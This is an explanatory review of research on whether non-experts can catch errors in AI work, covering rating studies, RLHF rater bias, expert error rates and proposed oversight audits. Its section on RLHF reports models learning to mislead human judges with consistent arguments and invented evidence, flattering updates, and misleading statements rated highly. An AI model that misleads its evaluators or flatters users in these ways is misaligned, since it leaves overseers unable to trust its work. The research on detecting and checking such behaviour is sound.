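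A lack of subject knowledge probably does not explain most of the consultants' difficulty, since analysing companies is their job. They faced the same pressure from the model as a complete outsider would, but were better equipped to resist it.

### Laypeople and professionals rating the same advice

In another type of study, people rate finished answers without talking to the AI. This comes closest to the manager reading a completed draft. If laypeople can judge the quality of these answers, their ratings should correlate with those of professionals.

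In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three AI models from 2025 answer 30 questions that patients had posted online. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The doctors saw clear differences, rating ChatGPT-5 above Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro for accuracy and completeness, and judging it to have the lowest potential for harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally.

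However, doctors rated qualities such as medical accuracy, while laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and easy to act on the answers were. A layperson could find three answers equally clear and still suspect that one was less accurate. The two groups agreed to some extent, since laypeople placed more trust in the Gemini answers that doctors considered more accurate. But laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors rated them as more accurate and complete, so someone who treats clarity as a sign of quality would tend to prefer the less accurate and complete answers.

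Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested a weaker language model from 2024 or earlier. Four doctors assessed its answers to 150 medical questions and placed 44% of them in a low-accuracy group. In three experiments, 300 laypeople then saw a selection of the AI's answers alongside answers written by doctors on a medical website. The doctors who assessed the AI's answers flagged almost no invented facts, so the laypeople had few bad answers to catch.

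Laypeople rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow the AI answers. When asked who had written an answer, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

One question was whether surgery to reduce the size of a patient's lungs would cure air trapped under the skin. The AI answered that it might, but that this was not guaranteed. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. The AI's answer is cautious and consistent, so a general habit of distrusting overconfident claims would not expose the problem.

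The comparison makes laypeople look somewhat worse than they were. An answer could be classed as low-accuracy because most of the doctors rating it chose "maybe" rather than wrong. The doctors' answers on the website were also often hurried and awkwardly written, which made them easy to match. Laypeople rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors' answers, so their ratings may have partly reflected accuracy. Medical experts were biased too, and rated AI answers higher when they did not know the source.

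*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK, using legal advice from lawyers and from a language model of 2024 or earlier. When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on the AI's advice, and this held in a second experiment. In the third, though, they could tell the two sources apart more often than chance.

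In one case, a builder was about to knock down a neighbour's house without permission. The lawyer cited a section of planning law that requires permission for development, including demolition. The AI cited a different section and said it banned demolition in conservation areas. A layperson probably could not tell whether this was the right section, but could use general reasoning to question the answer, because nobody had mentioned a conservation area.

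Schneiders and colleagues measured people's willingness to act on the advice but not its legal accuracy, so the preference for AI advice was not necessarily a mistake. Independent lawyers would have to grade both sets of advice to show whether it was.

### Novices who matched specialists

Other trials have found that AI can remove much of the difference between people from different fields. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, some of them using models from the GPT-4 family (2023 and 2024). Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced balanced proposals. As with the similar planning result at IG, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from people's judgement and how much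 from the model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is more informative on this point because the researchers also tested the models alone. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, worked on difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several AI models, mainly from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

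AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. On three of the four task sets that specialists had also attempted, novices with AI beat the specialists. This is the best evidence in these trials that someone without training can produce specialist-level answers. But the specialists had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't show that expertise stops mattering when everyone has AI.

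The novices often did worse than the models they were using. On a test of molecular biology, they scored 25%, while specialists scored 33% and the best model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, they scored 42% and the best model 61%. On one of the tests where they beat the specialists, they scored 41%, the same as the average model. Their success there is evidence of the models' capability rather than of the novices' ability to find the models' mistakes.

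Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was an exception. Novices with AI got 28% right on its biology questions, while the best model alone got 21%. The novices may have improved on the models' answers by comparing several models and asking them further questions. But a few participants discovered that the questions were available online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for this test early.

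About 83% of the novices with AI tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Still, those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The novices with AI were also far too confident. Answers they called 100% certain were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without AI.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which, unlike in Zhang's trial, people who kept more of an AI's output did worse. The two findings could both be right if the AI was better than its users in Zhang's trial, but in the other research was worse than its users or at least had flaws they could have fixed. People working in an unfamiliar field have trouble knowing which situation they are in.

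The same review covers an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues with a nearly representative sample of working-age people in the UK. A version of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier made their work faster and better on every task, but it did not narrow the gaps between people with different levels of education or different occupations. The tasks were general office work, so AI does not reliably narrow these gaps even when specialist knowledge matters less.

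Novices have gained less from AI when they had to carry out physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial. Access to AI did not make novices more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, although so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a benefit. AI did help them grow cells with fewer attempts and get further through the instructions. Those who used it more did not perform better. A novice can give a correct written answer by relying on the model, but laboratory work still requires them to recognise when something has gone wrong.

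## Who checks AI work in training, testing and research

The people in those trials were using finished models. AI developers also rely on people's judgements to train models, so a rater's mistake can affect the answers that users later receive.

### How ratings shape a model

*The Polite Liar* (2025) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, into three stages. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. Next, people pick the better of two answers to the same question, over many pairs, and a second AI system, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, developers train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People could not rate every answer produced in this last stage, so the reward model does it instead.

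The difference between two answers' scores determines how likely the reward model thinks people are to prefer one to the other. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the usual formula is

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose raters with no legal training compare two drafts of the forklift clause. The first frees the firm from paying for injuries. The second omits that term and warns that it may have no effect. If 70% of raters prefer the first because it seems to protect the firm better, the reward model learns to score it about 0.85 higher. Training then makes the model more likely to write clauses with the invalid term. Hiring more raters of the same kind would only measure the 70% more precisely, because averaging across raters tends to cancel out random slips but not a mistake that many raters make for the same reason.

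*The Polite Liar* reports that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one that expresses uncertainty. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's training data in which people were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It adds that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

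### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The best-known experiment on this problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right. They could see the story and the model's argument for its answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

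The researchers trained the reading model with either of two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of arguments about stories, and the other from users' comparisons of chatbots on a public website. They had too few ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

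| Task and reward | People's error rate before training | After | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot comparisons | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people's catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the drop was not due to carelessness.

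Many of the faults that training removed were visible errors. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which a careful reader could notice without knowing the story. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, with fewer of the mistakes people usually looked for. Its faulty programs could pass every test people wrote. If ordinary training has the same effect, general critical thinking becomes less useful, because training removes the errors it can detect and leaves others.

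Later work casts doubt on whether RLHF teaches language models to mislead humans. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the stories, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. For more than 85% of the questions, the extract given to the model in training was too short for it to work out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with full stories, a newer model and room to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

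Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the experiment with human judges or retrain the programming model. The original code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna's team would still be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the programming result. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

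In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argues that withholding the story imitates people who lack the time to check a long document. The missing story makes the experiment weak evidence about well-run training, but more relevant to oversight by non-experts. A reward model without the story, much like a rater who doesn't know the subject, can judge only how convincing an argument sounds.

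### Bad ratings are hard to notice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain each choice. On some trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. People missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". The result suggests that people's explanations are poor evidence that they had good reasons for their choices. It does not show that they could not tell the answers apart, because the page did not show the two side by side.

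Wu also trained reward models on ratings with some choices deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small reward model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average difference between its scores for better and worse answers, although a larger model could tolerate about 33%. Reversals did much more damage when they were concentrated among the closest comparisons, where raters without subject knowledge probably make most of their mistakes. A developer who checked only the reward model's accuracy could easily miss this damage.

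Inconsistent raters' errors do not always cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from a set of safety ratings changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. High ratings can also hide worse answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating. But in a test involving an imaginary marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

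### From general raters to professionals

Developers and researchers once relied mainly on general raters. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of studies in which people judged computer-written text. Only 28% of those studies used experts in the subject.

Developers now pay professionals to do much of this checking. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 doctors write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. An AI model then applies the criteria.

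Developers hire experts, but this doesn't prove that non-experts would fail. A company may want professionals because customers trust their approval, because they work faster, or because only they can write realistic tasks. Neither of OpenAI's tests gave the same answers to capable people from other fields and compared the two groups' catch rates and false alarm rates, so they can't establish whether the checking itself required expertise.

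Martin-Boyle and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They asked scientists to judge AI answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. One answer described how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using it. Both the scientist and an AI developer noticed that details were missing, but only the scientist saw that the answer also got the order of the tests wrong, because spotting that error required knowing what had actually happened.

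The scientists also missed errors, even in answers about their own papers. Ten of them judged answers first unaided and then with a list of 20 kinds of error. The list seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. A layperson could find many faulty citations by looking them up, so general checking habits can help even a paper's author.

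Fatigue may be one reason reviewers miss such errors. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found in *Plausibility as Failure* that evaluators relied more on fluency and other surface features as tasks became denser.

### How often experts disagree or miss errors

Expert errors can let bad work through. Because most experiments measure non-experts against expert judgements, these errors can also make a non-expert who was right look wrong.

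In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured expert error in several fields. In medicine, they chose 319 exam questions so that 80% of GPT-4's answers were wrong according to the official answers. Two clinicians reviewed each answer, typically spending 29 minutes on a question, and could search online. Individual clinicians agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time, and on 97 questions neither reviewer agreed with it.

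Some of those 97 cases are not clinicians' mistakes, because choosing questions that a strong model got "wrong" also selects questions with faulty official answers. Most of the clinicians had also trained in Britain, while the exam was American. The model's answer may have influenced them too. One clinician, who reviewed every question, agreed with the model on 69% of the first 149. After Recchia and colleagues warned the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions, this clinician's agreement with it fell to 58%, and agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The warning made no clear difference to the other clinicians. Automation bias can therefore affect people who know the subject, and knowing the model's track record may help some of them resist it.

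The table shows how often experts flagged faulty and sound work in each field. One expert checked the work in most cases, but the surgery figures come from a majority vote of three clinicians.

| Work checked | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 97.8% | 0.9% | about 109 |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar | 86.7% | 1.2% | about 72 |
| Sentences about US law | 81.6% | 3.6% | about 23 |
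| Sentences about surgery | 89.7% | 8.5% | about 11 |
| Answers to hard medical questions | 44.4% | 8.1% | about 5 |

The non-experts who questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban had a ratio of only 2.1. The comparison is inexact because they judged whole answers and their catch rate counted corrections, while the experts here only had to flag a fault. Recchia and colleagues also left out sentences that the experts who set the standard disagreed on, about one in six in contract law and one in five in surgery. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that subject knowledge greatly improves checking in these fields.

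Flagging an item is easier than explaining what is wrong with it. The expert identified the fault given in the official explanation for 59% of the faulty legal sentences and 34% of the faulty medical answers.

Programmers had the best ratio, probably because they can run a program to see whether it fails. Even so, Recchia and colleagues had to send 32 of 648 programming problems to a university lecturer because the reviewers disagreed with each other or with the original verdict.

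Experts also make mistakes when they write tests. Scientists who rechecked GPQA Diamond disputed seven of its 198 questions, or 3.5%, so faulty questions could account for much of the 5% that the best models still get wrong. When one of these models disagrees with an expert's answer, a developer has to ask more experts to find out which is wrong.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only about their own field. A heart specialist who can't say what is causing a patient's chest pain may still be able to rule out a heart attack.

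Suppose a test has 400 questions, each with four possible diagnoses: a heart attack, a torn aorta, a blood clot in the lung and acid reflux. For each question, the tester picks one of the four at random and asks a specialist in that condition whether it is the right diagnosis. The specialists will say yes about 100 times, which settles those questions. On the other 300 or so, they will only rule out one diagnosis.

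A model's accuracy can be worked out even from those 300 rejections. Let A be the model's accuracy and K the number of options. If specialists are always right, a correct model answer never matches the rejected option. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the tester was equally likely to ask about any of the wrong options. The share of questions on which the model chose the rejected option, h, should therefore be

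h = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = 1 − (K − 1)h

If the model chose the rejected option on 20 of the 300 questions, h is 6.7% and its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.067, or 80%. Calculating this estimate doesn't require knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

The estimate is less precise than one based on full answers. Its standard error is the square root of (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, which is 4.3 percentage points here, compared with 2.3 points with 300 full answers. Adding the 100 confirmed diagnoses reduces the error to about 2.9 points. To match the precision of a given number of full answers, the tester needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections, or 3.5 times as many in this example. For a test with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, the tester needs 71 times as many.

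The method also finds some individual mistakes. A model with 80% accuracy would get 60 of the 300 questions wrong, and the specialists' rejections would expose 20 of them. The other 40 would go undetected because the specialist ruled out a different wrong answer on those questions.

Even a few expert errors can distort the estimate. If 2% of the rejections wrongly ruled out the right diagnosis, the same model would appear about 76% accurate instead of 80%. Yin and colleagues created the specialists' answers from existing answer keys, so their tests support the mathematics but don't show how reliable real specialists would be. The disagreements among clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* suggest that expert errors could be a serious problem.

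The method also requires a fixed list of answers, each belonging to one field. Yin and colleagues suggest it could help trace a software fault, because each engineer could rule out their own part of the system. It would not suit the forklift clause, which has no such list. Where the method works, each reviewer has to know less but still needs domain knowledge.

### When AI writes more than people can read

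Experts can also lose track of work in their own field if there is too much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic says that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. The person could do this without understanding the result.

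Some staff at AI companies say they no longer keep up. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code. These are individual remarks, not measurements, but they come from people who know enough to review the code, and their expertise offers little protection if they approve it without reading it.

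Bodkin and colleagues measured how review is changing in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects, whose code and discussions are public. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. In both periods, another person formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the share reviewed this way fell from about half to less than 30%, or to about 40% in projects active throughout.

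Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Much of this drop may come from the increase in code, since the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code would lower the rate to about 35%. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but giving each line less attention. Fewer comments could also mean that the code has improved, and open-source projects may differ from AI companies.

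One response is to have people control a few important decisions instead of reading everything. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social science studies. When the agents worked without human approval and wrote their own analysis code, 72% of 100 studies had a critical failure, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. The rate was 16% when fixed code handled the data and people approved the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication.

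The comparison changed the code and the human role at the same time, although 80 further runs suggest that each change helped. People could also stop a faulty study, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking bad work rather than producing better work. Even with these safeguards, 35% of studies lacked a credible way to establish cause and effect. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether non-experts could have made the three decisions equally well.

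### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test reviewers' understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or software, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would have to explain how the work was designed, how it behaves, why they made the main choices and what the results mean. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

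Someone in the group would have to be able to answer each important question, but no one person would need to understand everything. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general don't know. If the group failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the gap was fixed. Individuals would not be punished, which should reduce the temptation to bluff.

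Auditors would check only a sample. If staff do not understand a share f of the work, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. With f at 5%, it takes 90.

No AI company has tried the scheme. Staff might cram before the meeting, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access might be reluctant to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice and follow-up questions to prevent cramming, and outside supervision of the auditors to limit conflicts of interest. They also expect staff to be more careful if they know they might be audited, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

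Bodkin and colleagues say nobody has shown AI review of the code to be good enough to replace human understanding, although some AI developers would argue that AI systems can do the review instead. Their scheme wouldn't prove the work correct, because a team can understand its design thoroughly and still be wrong about it. They want auditors to be as technically qualified as subject experts. A generalist could notice evasions and contradictions in the answers, but might not realise that a fluent explanation was false.

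STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has already adopted a simpler version of this idea by requiring each submission to include a video of one author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The experimental rules also limit each author to five submissions and make submissions public under the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. By November 2026 the conference had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for earlier editions.

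A video takes reviewers much less time than an oral examination, and having to appear on camera may discourage people from submitting work they can't explain. But an author could read out a script written by an AI model, and a reviewer watching the video can't interrupt with a question.

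## Workforce plans that leave the technical substance to machines

STOC's organisers expect authors to understand the papers they submit. Many plans for the wider workforce require less of this understanding, because they leave the technical work to machines and rely on people for judgement.

Nils Gilman makes the liberal-arts case for such a plan in *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, an April 2026 essay in Noema magazine. He argues that when technology makes one part of a job cheap, the remaining parts become more valuable. Computers made bookkeeping cheap, and AI is now doing the same to drafting, calculation and coding, so people should earn more from persuading, negotiating and making decisions in confusing situations. For Gilman, the most valuable skill is now "the capacity to evaluate a hundred AI-generated options" and see which connections matter. He calls the advice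 to learn to code almost obsolete. He also thinks deep specialisation is risky, because a software update can overtake a single technical niche, and recommends a broad education across the sciences, arts and humanities.

One of his examples is a transit planner who no longer simulates traffic and instead combines findings about passengers' mental health, summer heat, unequal access and the arrival of driverless vehicles. A broadly educated person might be very good at this, but someone still has to know whether each finding is sound.

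### Plans that keep some subject knowledge

Gilman does not think general judgement is enough. He says workers will need enough hands-on experience to have "good domain judgment", and his example of someone who adds value to an AI-drafted contract is a lawyer. Justina Nixon-Saintil, an IBM executive, similarly told Fortune (2025) that she wants recruits who understand "the work enough to make the right judgment calls". One model for preparing students to question AI, according to Washington Monthly (2026), is a University of Arizona degree that connects the humanities to business, engineering and medicine.

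Other versions of the plan leave out subject knowledge. Julie Teigland (2026), in *EY Global Vice Chair*, defines "AI fluency" as operating the tools, evaluating their outputs for relevance, and knowing when to intervene. In ABC News' *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026), Maria Flynn of the nonprofit Jobs for the Future recommends "durable skills" such as ethical judgement and conflict resolution. These skills are worth teaching, but a person can recognize that a contract clause is relevant, and negotiate it tactfully with the customer, without noticing that part of it has no legal effect.

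Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi (2026), in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, disagrees with people who would drop subject knowledge. He argues that AI has made answers easier to produce but not easier to understand or verify. He thinks both defining a problem and checking the answer require expertise in the subject.

The practical disagreement is about how much knowledge is enough. The marketing specialists' results at IG suggest that knowledge of a neighbouring field is sometimes enough. The forklift manager also has useful knowledge that a lawyer lacks, such as whether customers' own employees drive the trucks.

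### What employers' surveys can show

IBM (2026) surveyed personnel chiefs and employees about the skills that AI requires. The survey covered 1,500 personnel chiefs and 8,800 employees, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI makes critical thinking a workforce priority*. Seventy-one percent of the personnel chiefs called the ability to supervise, validate and override AI outputs the workforce's most essential skill, but only 29% of employees ranked judgement as important. IBM's full report is titled *Designing the Thinking Organization*.

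The gap of 42 percentage points suggests that employees undervalue oversight, but asking about supervising AI is different from asking about good judgement. The two groups were only eight points apart on critical thinking and problem framing, which 57% of personnel chiefs and 49% of employees placed among the most important skills.

Surveys like this can show what employers want and worry about, but not whether people with good general judgement find errors, because nobody gives the respondents faulty work to check. A personnel chief could call validation essential without knowing whether the company's staff can do it. IBM and EY also sell AI services and advice, so they benefit when companies reorganise around AI.

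IBM's survey is more useful on the conditions in which people review AI work. It found that 43% of employees said they get the blame when something goes wrong with AI, and 41% of personnel chiefs believed staff might not feel safe challenging its outputs. A manager who notices that a contract has two conflicting liability limits may still sign it for fear of delaying a sale. Where the personnel chief helped choose which decisions people should keep, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI, compared with 43% where the personnel department only gave advice. This is a correlation, and companies that involve the personnel chief in this choice may also treat their staff better in other ways.

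Checking also takes time that companies may not have planned for. Four in five HR chiefs said AI creates "invisible" work, including checking its recommendations and fixing its mistakes.

### What workers say about their own thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about specific tasks instead of general priorities. They surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of that use. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples.

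People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with roughly half the odds. But each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output, with about 36% higher odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that building workers' expertise might therefore lead to more critical thinking, but say their results do not establish cause and effect.

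Nobody graded the work, so these results don't measure how well people detect errors. Suppose the manager reads the forklift clause twice, checks the figures, compares it with other hire contracts and signs it without noticing the invalid term. A lawyer rejects the same clause at a glance. In a survey, the manager might report far more critical thinking than the lawyer.

Confidence in AI can be justified, since it is reasonable to check a model less on a task it nearly always gets right. Self-confidence can also be misplaced, and Lee and colleagues note that some participants confused needing less effort for the task with needing less effort to think critically.

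The participants' own explanations are more informative about subject knowledge. Fifty-eight described obstacles to inspecting AI answers, including not knowing enough about the topic. One said it was hard to tell whether a translation or the answer to a maths problem was right. Another did not know how to improve a document ChatGPT had helped to write after it was criticised. Other obstacles were unrelated to knowledge; for example, a sales representative with a daily quota said there was little time to think about the results.

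Some checks combined general critical thinking with specialist knowledge. A nurse compared an AI-written leaflet for diabetes patients to her hospital's guidelines. A careful layperson could have done the same, but might not have known which guidelines applied.

### Do managers need to know the work?

Some managers already supervise people in other professions. If they do as well as managers who know the work, that would be some evidence for the plan.

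The management researcher Amanda Goodall has found evidence that organizations perform better when their leaders are experts in the core work. In a 2011 study of leading American hospitals for cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease, she found that those run by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher than those run by professional managers. In an earlier study of British research universities, she found that those led by more highly cited scholars went on to perform better. Goodall argues that expert leaders understand the core work, set higher standards for it and have more credibility with the people doing it.

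These findings are also correlations. A strong hospital may find it easier to attract a distinguished doctor as its leader. The hospital study included only highly ranked hospitals, and the rankings partly reflected their reputation among doctors. The university study followed performance after the leader's appointment, which makes it less likely that success attracted the leader, but a university that was already improving might still have attracted a better scholar. In a 2017 review, Robyn Clay-Williams and colleagues found few studies that directly compared medical and non-medical managers.

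Leading an organisation is also different from checking its work. A hospital's chief executive rarely reviews a diagnosis, so Goodall's results could be explained by doctors making better leaders for reasons unrelated to spotting errors.

Defenders of general managers can reply that people have long supervised specialists indirectly. A hospital manager with no medical training can still check surgeons' licences, compare infection rates, investigate complaints and ask another surgeon for an opinion. A forklift firm can choose a lawyer who has professional insurance and a good reputation. These methods often work, and they don't require managers to train in the specialist's field.

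But most of these indirect checks depend on other specialists. Doctors decide who gets a medical licence, and another surgeon has to give the second opinion. The manager can also expect surgeons to catch many of their own mistakes before anyone else sees them. If an AI model replaces the surgeon or lawyer and the company keeps only the general manager, the manager loses the specialist's own checking and a colleague to ask. The experience of managing human specialists therefore better supports keeping some specialists than doing without them.

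### Where future reviewers would learn the work

Most specialists learned their subject by doing the tasks that AI now does. A lawyer who recognises an invalid clause has probably drafted many clauses and had a senior colleague correct them. Gilman worries that companies will cut the junior jobs where people learn judgement, and he compares doing so to eating seed corn.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens to learning when AI does the work. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant capable of writing the full solution, and everyone could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

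The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the group without it. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and explain faults in code. Programmers need that ability to check AI-written code.

People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught people how the library worked. They also watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways people used the assistant.

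| How people used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
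| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The table suggests that people can still learn while using AI if they use it to understand the work. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers assumed. The trial was at least much narrower than that claim. Participants spent about an hour on a library they had no particular reason to remember, and a professional who needed it every day might learn it later. However, the participants used a chat assistant, and newer AI agents can complete whole tasks with less human involvement, which may leave people even less opportunity to learn.

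*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, from 2018 to 2025, and reports on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those who appeared on the rosters of major competitions. Some people may use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practising. Their AI-assisted work can look the same, so an employer would need a test without AI to tell them apart.

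In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey from November, professional programmers also said they read documentation and learned new languages less when they worked with AI. The researchers add that engineers are getting better at designing software and directing AI agents, skills that may matter more in future. Most interviewees in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said learning with AI tends to be shallower. Junior developers now ask AI how to write a piece of code and go to senior colleagues mainly about business rules, project conventions and the overall design.

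Experienced people may lose skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Their specialist knowledge did not prevent the decline. However, the researchers compared different patients at different times, so something other than AI could have caused part of the drop.

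The evidence on junior jobs is also suggestive. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 13% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring in technology may explain some of the difference. In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found tentative signs that hiring of young people had slowed in exposed occupations, but no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

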